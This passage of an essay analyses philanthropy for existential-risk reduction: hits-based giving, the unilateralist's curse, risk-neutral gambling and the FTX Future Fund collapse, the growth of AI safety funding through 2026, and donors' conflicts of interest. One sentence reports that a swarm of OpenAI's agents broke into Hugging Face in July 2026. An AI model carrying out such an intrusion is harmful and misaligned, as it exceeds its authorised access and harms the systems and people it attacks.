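Suppose a donor makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing and one produces $50 million in benefits. Overall, she has still produced $5 in benefits for every dollar she spent.

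A donor who makes ten grants can't know in advance that exactly one will succeed. If each has an independent 10% chance, all ten will fail about a third of the time. If each has only a 1% chance, the portfolio is bad.

| | 10% chance of a hit | 1% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of ten grants | $50 million | $5 million |
| Benefit per dollar | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 35% | 90% |

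The donor breaks even at a 2% chance, but it is very hard to tell 1% from 10% by judgement alone. Her early results won't help much either. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, ten failures in a row should raise her confidence in 1% only to 72%. After 50 straight failures she could be over 99% sure, but by then she would have spent $50 million.

Breaking even is also too low a standard for a donor who could buy bednets instead. If a successful project does twice as much good per dollar as bednets, more than half her projects must succeed to beat them. If it does 30 times as much, just over 1 in 30 is enough. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that supports hits-based giving, describes how the research group Rethink Priorities compared seven vaccine research programmes with a bednet charity. Four looked considerably worse than bednets. The best did about twice as well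 as bednets if 60% of people were vaccinated, and smallpox research did up to 30 times as well if the disease was eradicated.

The essay also cites venture capital figures from the investment firm Horsley Bridge. In funds that returned more than five times their investors' money, about 20% of deals produced 90% of the returns. These funds had more losing deals than funds that did somewhat less well, but their big wins returned about 70 times the stake, compared with about 20 times in average funds.

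A high failure rate can go with excellent results, but these figures don't show that it causes them. The best funds were better at finding very large successes, and a donor who copies their failure rate without their skill will lose more often. About 40% of the deals lost money, a far smaller share than the 90% of grants that Karnofsky was prepared to see fail.

### Losses larger than the stake

A grant can do harm far beyond its cost, whereas shareholders in a failed company usually lose only what they paid for their shares. One reader of the essay on venture capital and philanthropy objected to its comparison of giving with prospecting for gold, because a prospector can't find a negative amount of gold. A grant to reduce existential risk could draw attention to dangerous information, pay for a dangerous experiment or intensify competition between AI companies.

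In the portfolio of ten grants, suppose one of the nine failures does $60 million of harm. The hit is still worth $50 million, but the grants together leave the world $10 million worse off, not counting the $10 million the donor spent on them.

Karnofsky's worst-case test is meant to catch such grants, but it works only if someone can foresee the harm. When staff can't tell whether a project's long-run effects will be good or bad, funding more projects of the same kind doesn't average out the harm.

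### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful projects are also more likely to find a funder when several donors judge them separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens even if every donor is well informed and wants only to do good.

Suppose a project's true value is −1, so nobody should fund it. Each donor estimates the value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A donor will think the project worthwhile if her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. If N donors make independent estimates and each has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one funds the project is

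1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that the project goes ahead is 16% with one donor, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. The average donor still judges the project correctly, but the most optimistic donor decides whether it goes ahead. The more donors there are, the more optimistic that person is likely to be.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one person who expected little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

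One remedy is for donors to vote. If five donors decide separately whether to fund the project, there is a 58% chance that at least one does. If they agree to act only when at least three are in favour, the chance that it gets funded falls to 3%. Donors who can't consult each other can require a higher estimate of a project's value before funding it. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, each of four donors should act only if her estimate is above 1 instead of above zero.

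The curse is a particular problem for hits-based giving, because a funder who wants to support ideas that others reject is looking for cases where she is the most optimistic person. Karnofsky recognized part of this problem when he warned that a funder who backs exciting projects without understanding them may end up with those others turned down for good reasons.

A rule of going along with the majority would have drawbacks too. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear the rule would have done more good than harm in the past, since much of what people now see as progress began with someone defying their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the rule. If the funders of McCormick's day had voted on the pill, they might well have rejected it.

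But people may remember successful mavericks better than the ones who did damage. A donor loses little by acting alone when the worst result is a wasted grant. She has much more reason to ask whether other informed funders have turned a project down if it could do permanent harm, as research on a dangerous pathogen might.

### No price and no exit

Venture investors eventually find out how they did. When a company raises more money, new investors have to agree to a price for its shares, and a sale or stock market listing shows what the early stake was worth. Donors have no such price to go by. Tallinn gave small sums first and more to people who became productive, much as a venture fund invests in successive rounds, but he could observe only the work they produced.

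In work on existential risk, a hit is a catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose a grant raises humanity's chance of avoiding extinction this century from 90% to 90.1%. If people are still here in 2100, that will be almost no evidence that the grant worked, because they were almost as likely to survive without it.

Coefficient Giving names several of its own hits. Its grants helped David Baker's laboratory develop AI tools for designing proteins, work that contributed to his 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was the first major funder of a movement to allow more housing, and it funded campaigns in which over 2,700 companies promised to stop using caged hens. These successes are evidence of good judgement in general, but none of them involved preventing a catastrophe. It also lists disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19, where most of the proposed government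 money never came.

The famous historical hits are poor evidence of how often such bets succeed, because people remember successes more easily than failures. Karnofsky acknowledged this but thought the examples came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed to test hits-based giving by adding up the big successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and dividing the total by everything they had spent. He offered $1,500 to anyone who did the work, later raised it to $2,000, and found a volunteer. The project stopped in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the few that did usually had records only from after 2000.

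Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, counted results for a smaller set of 23 grants, totaling $803,650, that the fund had made at least two years earlier. He relied mostly on brief internet searches.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
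| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which fits the figures if the total includes five grants he did not assess because of a possible conflict of interest. He found the rate disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

The rate can't show that, because the results of hits-based giving depend on the size of the biggest successes. A fund that fails 95% of the time could achieve much more than one that succeeds half the time. One grant in the best category gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere notes that the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change, which is much harder to measure. Even if they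 do, donors would still have to work out whether the new researchers made AI safer.

### When a donor should gamble

Donors also borrowed risk neutrality, the practice of judging a gamble only by its average result, from investing. Most people are not risk-neutral with their own money. A second billion dollars improves a billionaire's life much less than the first did, so she would be foolish to bet everything on a coin toss.

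In an interview published by 80,000 Hours (2022), the host Rob Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. His guest, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, completely agreed. He argued that doing more good never becomes less valuable, and that the world could probably use at least $100 billion before good ways to spend it ran out.

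The argument is sound for a small donor. A gift of $20,000 buys twice as many bednets as one of $10,000, and the charity will still need more money. An even chance of giving $20,000 or nothing is therefore worth as much to the donor's cause, on average, as a certain $10,000.

The comparison with venture investing fails for a donor who provides much of a field's funding, because each additional dollar she gives then does less good. If returns are logarithmic, she should accept a double-or-nothing bet only if her chance of winning is high enough.

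| Donor's fortune | Money the field gets from others | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 billion | just over 50% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 63% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 87% |

If returns are logarithmic, a bet with a 51% chance of winning is worth taking only if the donor's fortune is less than about 4% of what everyone else gives. If a cause needs $50 million before it achieves anything, a donor with $25 million might do better to gamble for the rest.

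Small donors should also be more careful if their wealth rises and falls together. To the charities they support, a thousand people who all hold the same cryptocurrency are much like one large donor. NTI learned the danger of depending on one asset when Ted Turner's shares lost most of their value.

### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried was willing to take risk neutrality much further. In the interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether someone who wants to maximise total happiness should be risk-neutral about it. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing.

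Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that people would not have settled the second planet anyway. He also asked how anyone could know those were the odds, but set that aside. When Cowen said that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Suppose the stake is money. Each round doubles it with a probability of 0.51, so expected wealth grows by a factor of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. After ten rounds it has grown by

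1.02^10 ≈ 1.22,

or 22%. But the chance of having anything left is

0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%. A player who wins every time has 1,024 times as much as she started with, and this one outcome accounts for the whole average. The eleventh round has a positive expected value too, as does every round after it. Someone who follows that rule never has a reason to stop, and is certain to lose everything eventually. Beckstead and Thomas's story of the devil's tickets has the same structure, with each trade looking good and the series ending in disaster.

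A player can profit from the same odds by betting less. Her money grows fastest in the long run if each time she stakes a fraction of it equal to her chance of winning minus her chance of losing, which here is 2%. After 10,000 rounds she would typically have about seven times what she started with. The same stake is right for a donor who provides all of a field's money, if returns to funding are logarithmic.

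None of this refutes Bankman-Fried's answer about the Earths, because he assumed that a second Earth would be worth as much as the first. A commenter on *Would you destroy a better world to save this one?* argued that the value of each extra Earth must eventually fall, because once every kind of flourishing life exists, another copy adds almost nothing.

Bankman-Fried did have some reason to expect falling returns on money, though. He told Cowen that few people could start and lead projects, and that donors needed new ways to spend money before they could use all the funding effective altruism was about to have. He still thought donors could spend billions of dollars a year extremely well.

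### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill was on the team. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

The fund moved quickly. Its first open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $50 million for work on AI, biological risks and recovery from catastrophe.

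It also gave more than 100 people their own budgets and let them propose grants, to draw on their local knowledge. With so many people looking for projects, the unilateralist's curse was a danger, so fund staff screened each proposal for possible harm and usually decided within 72 hours.

By 1 September the fund had promised $210 million, $50 million of it through these outside grantmakers, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Less than that reached the recipients. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the fund's grants at around $100 million, though it doesn't separate money paid from money promised.

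On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said it looked as if the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Grantees who had hired staff or turned down other money because they had been promised funding now had to find a new funder, at the same time as others in the field. Wiblin had introduced Bankman-Fried that spring as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

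### Fraud and expected value

Cowen (2024) returned to the interview after Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* reproduces remarks Judge Lewis Kaplan made at the sentencing. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm, Alameda, was spending FTX customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. "The funds were not his to use," he said. He also called Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth.

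Defenders of expected-value reasoning can reply that Bankman-Fried's crime was taking other people's money, which risk neutrality doesn't permit. A donor may gamble with her own fortune, but customers who deposit money for safekeeping haven't agreed to that risk. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky had already ruled out deception and warned that people convinced of unconventional ideas had done great harm by ignoring ordinary ethics. An honest calculation would also have included the losses to customers, the unpaid grantees and the damage to the causes Bankman-Fried supported.

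Critics can answer that this makes honesty depend on the calculation. Someone who accepts a 99.88% chance of ruin for a higher average return may also accept a small chance of getting caught, especially if he thinks the money could save many lives. People who do such calculations alone and want a particular answer are likely to underestimate the harm. On this view, the rule against deception has to rest on something other than the calculation, and nobody should reopen it because the stakes look high.

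FTX's collapse can't settle this dispute. Many donors use expected value theory without committing fraud, and much fraud is committed by people who don't use it. A bad result also doesn't show that a gamble was unwise, since good bets often lose. Bankman-Fried's public estimates are weak evidence too. In early 2022 he put the chance that he would end up giving less than $1 billion at under 10%, but according to Kaplan he knew about risks he wasn't telling his listeners about.

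His account of starting FTX shows a more specific mistake. He gave the exchange a 20% chance of success and multiplied that by its possible profits, which counted failure as roughly zero. He left out the possibility that it would fail after taking deposits from the public, when the result could be far below zero. Donors who follow the venture model make the same mistake when they count a failed grant as merely wasted money and ignore the harm it could do.

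80,000 Hours later added a notice to the interview saying that it no longer endorsed its portrayal of Bankman-Fried as a positive example. Wiblin also published clarifications of his views on diminishing returns and risk aversion, according to the podcast listing for *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022).

Some of the damage would have happened without fraud. If Bankman-Fried had lost only his own fortune in an honest gamble, FTX's customers would have kept their money, but the Future Fund's grantees would still have gone unpaid. He provided too much of this small field's funding to be risk-neutral about it.

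## What the money bought

The failure of the FTX Future Fund left many grantees unpaid, but the field kept growing. In 2014, groups working on existential risk from AI spent less than $2 million. In 2026, donors expect to give about a thousand times as much. But the early donors wanted to reduce the risk rather than enlarge the field. Some of them also put money into the companies building the technology they feared.

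### How spending grew

There is no good count of spending on existential risk in the 2000s, but known gifts suggest that work on nuclear weapons received far more than work on AI. NTI planned to spend $50 million a year, while Peter Thiel's first offer to the Singularity Institute was $100,000. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation alone gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, before starting its last major programme in 2015.

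AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) was an early count of spending on AI safety. In 2014, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the work and spent $1.75 million between them. Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. The paper forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

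This total covers only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. It leaves out people working on near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons. The company figures are guesses that assume a cost of $300,000 per researcher. A researcher who left a poorly funded charity for OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to the total while doing much the same work.

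Toby Ord later put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Coefficient Giving has since become by far the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the amounts the organization has committed, some of which grantees will spend in later years.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
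| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, as much as in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a website where donors choose projects in public. The listed amounts total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because they count some money twice, since Coefficient Giving supports some of the smaller grantmakers, and include some work on other causes. For example, the $100 million listed for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also covers animal welfare. But the totals leave out most of governments' and AI companies'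 own spending on safety.

Public records also lag behind the giving. In November 2025, *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reported that grants by effective altruists had fallen steadily since 2022, although data added later changed some of its conclusions. Coefficient Giving then announced that it had directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, its highest total ever and more than 50% above the year before. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public list of grants still omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research group called Resolution.

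### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

Private money for nuclear risk shrank while money for AI grew. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear work, announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million of grants, ending in 2023. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors had been giving about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur.

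Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million. But the FTX Future Fund, which was going to provide money on that scale, collapsed a few months later. Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants and did not step in. By one estimate, private funding fell to about $30 million a year.

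The MacArthur Foundation spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020, mainly to reduce the world's stocks of nuclear weapons material. An outside evaluation in 2020 credited its grantees with credible policy proposals, small reductions in the production and storage of this material, and help in keeping diplomatic channels open. But the evaluators could not see how the work would lead to the foundation's main goals, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* gives this as a reason for ending the programme, which always had a time limit.

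The funder's exit leaves room for new donors, but it is also a reason for caution. The funder was well informed, had tried one approach at length, and concluded that it would not reach its goals in time, so more money for that approach would probably achieve little. The evaluation is much weaker evidence about other nuclear work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says private donors give a total of only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial talks between rival powers that involve the United States. Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders of these talks and would like others to join it.

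Some money has returned. A group of funders announced by the Carnegie Corporation of New York received nearly 500 applications for work on nuclear dangers and chose 12 projects, worth $5.44 million in total, or about a third of what MacArthur used to give each year. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*) that the nuclear field had suffered more than the others MacArthur was leaving, partly because it was so small. Grantees have an interest in more funding, and Toma, who has worked in the field for many years, wants more too. But she also thinks some funders had kept organisations running for years with too little money to do much good, so some closures may have done little harm.

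Nuclear risk looks neglected only if one ignores government spending. The United States spends $63.4 billion a year on its nuclear forces, more than a thousand times what private donors gave to nuclear issues. Toma replies that governments spend this money on their own security, which can conflict with humanity's, and that private donors pay for the independent experts who can challenge those governments.

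### What the early donors can point to

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it jumpstarted the field of AI safety in 2015. It deserves much of the credit for the field's later size, but rather less for starting it, because MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already at work. AI Impacts attributes the growth of smaller technical projects in 2016 to Future of Life Institute grants that Elon Musk had mostly funded. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates Open Philanthropy's large increase in giving to the same year.

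The effect of donations is easiest to trace in research institutes. Few other funders were interested in the early years, so without its main donor an institute would probably have closed or never opened. Berger made this claim about the research group Redwood Research in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He is judging his own organisation's grants, but he is probably right about a group it helped to start and still supports.

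Redwood also gives funders a concrete example of useful work. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Without donations to Redwood, OpenAI would have had fewer independent experts to turn to. But it could have hired others, and investigating one attack doesn't show that another is less likely.

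It is harder to say what a single donor achieved when several were willing to fund the same work. FAR.AI, another research institute, secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If one of them had refused, the others might have given more.

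Donors also funded training. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. The programme's first group under its present name, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time on AI safety or security.

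The early grant clearly helped MATS to grow, but the 80% figure doesn't show how many of those people would have done something else without the programme. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people that capable and interested might have found jobs in the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS, so his account of the programme is not independent.

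Donors contributed less directly to the creation of government bodies. Coefficient Giving says MATS graduates make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some government AI safety institutes, so donors can plausibly claim to have supplied some of the experts governments hired. But governments had other reasons to act, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. We would need more evidence, such as accounts from the officials involved, to conclude that the institutes wouldn't exist without the donations.

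Private and public money now mix, which makes credit harder to assign. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for research on giving AI systems the right goals. Manifund lists charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers.

The evidence that donations bought public attention is the weakest. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at an institute funded partly by donations, and the book changed some influential people's minds, including Karnofsky's. But most people began to pay attention when they could use powerful AI themselves, and the companies that built those products had far more money than the donors.

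### Money for AI companies

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, less than a year after his gift to the Future of Life Institute. He wanted a non-profit rival to Google, which had bought DeepMind, because he feared that one company would control AI. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Tallinn invested in DeepMind early, partly to have a voice for safety inside it. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with a strong emphasis on safety. By 2023 he was saying he wasn't sure Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. That year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

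In 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. It expected the main benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

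It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. The limits of a board's power became clear in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors used their formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

Critics within effective altruism argue that people worried about safety made the danger worse. They say OpenAI rapidly built larger models while presenting itself as careful, and that Anthropic then competed with it, which pushed both companies to move faster. Some believe these two decisions brought powerful AI so much closer that no amount of safety work since could make up for it.

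Defenders can reasonably reply that Google would have developed such systems anyway, and that Open Philanthropy's grant of a few tens of millions of dollars mattered little next to the billions that Microsoft, Google and Amazon later invested. But this is hard to reconcile with the donors' own belief that early money does much more than later money. If a small gift in 2017 could do a great deal for the young field of AI safety, one to a young AI company could also have had a large effect.

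A small acceleration might be enough to outweigh the benefits. If the $30 million brought a dangerous system forward by one month, safety researchers would lose a month of preparation, worth about $150 million at the rate donors expect to give in 2026. If the system came only an hour sooner, the loss would be about $200,000, and even modest influence on the board could have been worth more. Nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth.

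Open Philanthropy had made grants to both OpenAI, whose agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Redwood, which helped investigate it.

### Is the work still neglected?

The early donors could call AI risk neglected without much dispute. By late 2026, whether it is still neglected depends on what it is compared with. The table compares the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026 with some other totals.

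| Compared with | Yearly amount | AI safety giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups in 2014 | $1.75 million | about 1,000 times as much |
| Private nuclear funding, 2014–2020 | $47 million | about 40 times as much |
| Tuberculosis research worldwide | $800 million | more than twice as much |
| Philanthropy and aid for malaria | $2.5 billion | about three quarters |
| Cancer research worldwide | $80 billion | about 2% |

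Governments have spent less than donors of this size. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, an unusually large sum for a government at the time. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that in August 2026 alone.

People who think the work is still neglected usually compare its funding with what AI companies spend. The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, and safety donations come to less than 1% of that. Staffing looks similarly uneven. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) thinks everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

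This comparison is a fair criticism of the companies' priorities, but a donor can't learn from it what her next dollar would do. A data centre costs billions because chips and electricity are expensive, and a safety team may not need nearly as much. The comparison is more useful when safety researchers need the same chips, as they increasingly do. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money for computing.

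If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, a thousandfold rise in funding means that the next dollar achieves a thousandth of what it did in 2014. But Coefficient Giving found in early 2025 that more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier to run, so its technical team was no longer held back mainly by a lack of promising ideas. A donor who now thinks powerful AI is ten times as likely to arrive soon may also value the work ten times as highly. Even then, each dollar would have to achieve 100 times as much on the same problem to cancel out the growth in funding.

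Greaves and MacAskill assumed that spending $1 billion would remove at least 1% of the risk from AI. Donors now give more than that each year. If the assumption was right, they have already bought something extremely valuable, but nobody has found a way to check.

Many funders now say that people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is its main constraint on doing more. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new employee there would direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually sit unspent. The post is a recruitment advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage. But Manifund estimates that about 75 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI, which comes to at least $13 million per person in 2026.

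When a large funder already has unspent money, another gift may only add to it. A small donor could do more by finding projects that the large funders haven't examined. One small grant round in 2026, called grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the $1 million available covered only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. At the round's average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost less than $2 million, a tiny sum for the field.

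The main source of small grants has also changed. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals and grants for work close to policy. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 grants, nearly all in 2026, averaging about $7,000. Individuals who want to start in the field therefore seem to have more sources of money than a year earlier, but policy work may not.

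Political campaigning is still the most clearly underfunded area, which donors would miss if they judged the field by its research budgets. Tax rules limit how much American charities can lobby and forbid them to support candidates, so most large donors prefer research. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safety rules, while an opposing group with backing from OpenAI had raised more than $125 million.

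### Donors with AI wealth

Much more money may be coming. In January 2026, Anthropic's co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have also promised company shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, 5% of the resulting $37 billion would be enough to double present funding for AI safety.

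These are forecasts about shares that most of the donors can't yet sell. A slump in AI companies would hurt many of the new donors at once and could leave their grantees as short of money as Turner's and Bankman-Fried's were.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is slower to disclose its grants. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million in 2026.

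Donors who own shares in AI companies have a conflict of interest when they fund work on AI risk. A finding that a company's models are dangerous, or a law that slows their release, could lower the value of the shares that pay for the research. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how effective altruism drew people into AI companies, which made some of them rich, and how their donations now support groups that are supposed to oversee those companies. Even if donors never interfere, a grantee may avoid criticism that it thinks will cost it funding.

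*Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, avoids depending on AI companies for funding by refusing their money, but still needs their permission to test. No law requires the companies to give METR access, so it could lose the chance to examine the next model if its findings are harsh.

The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes none from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no direct financial interest in those companies. But it still hopes to attract new donors, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient has reorganised itself into separate funds that outside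 donors can join. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation".

Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has the same conflict of interest. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants, $34 million of it from him and $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it and ways to switch systems off, all of which could make AI companies less valuable. His investment has not stopped him from funding work that could reduce its value.

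## What besides the argument draws these donors

Jaan Tallinn funds measures that could lower the value of his own shares, which suggests he believes the argument for reducing existential risk. But many people have heard the argument, and very few have given away millions of dollars because of it. Those who have are mostly technology founders and investors, and something in their background may have made them easier to convince.

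### A minority of rich technologists

Most people who get rich from technology don't fund this work. According to *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018), six of the ten wealthiest Americans had made their money in the industry: Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. None of the six was an early donor to work on AI risk, though Gates recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in 2023 signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

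Several heads of large technology companies have dismissed the danger from AI. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In 2018 Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. AI has improved a great deal since then, and some of them may have changed their minds.

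Page reportedly thinks that AI could kill everyone but dismisses efforts to prevent this as "speciesist", because he doesn't think it matters much whether machines replace humans.

A group can supply many of a cause's donors even if most of its members ignore the cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 billionaires made their money in technology and 900 made it elsewhere, and that ten in each group fund work on existential risk. Half the donors come from technology, and technology billionaires are nine times as likely as the others to fund this work. Yet 90% of them don't fund it. The example shows why a trait that nearly all founders share, such as skill with computers, can be only part of the explanation.

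### How most people judge extinction

Donors don't seem to stand out for thinking extinction likely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. A separate survey of 80 experts had found a median of 6%. Most people don't think the problem is hopeless either, since 92% of one American sample said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

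But when 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. In another sample, the median American said the chance of extinction this century would need to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgements in two experiments. In one, they asked some of 1,000 American participants to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, so that extinction would seem larger by comparison. This lowered the median probability that people required from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants had to divide limited resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare, the exercise made almost no difference. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favour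 preventing extinction, the average was 0.64 with the exercise and 0.54 without. In the other experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change people's priorities.

So most people don't reject the cause merely because nobody has shown them how to multiply a probability by a loss. But fifteen minutes is very short compared with years spent writing software or choosing investments.

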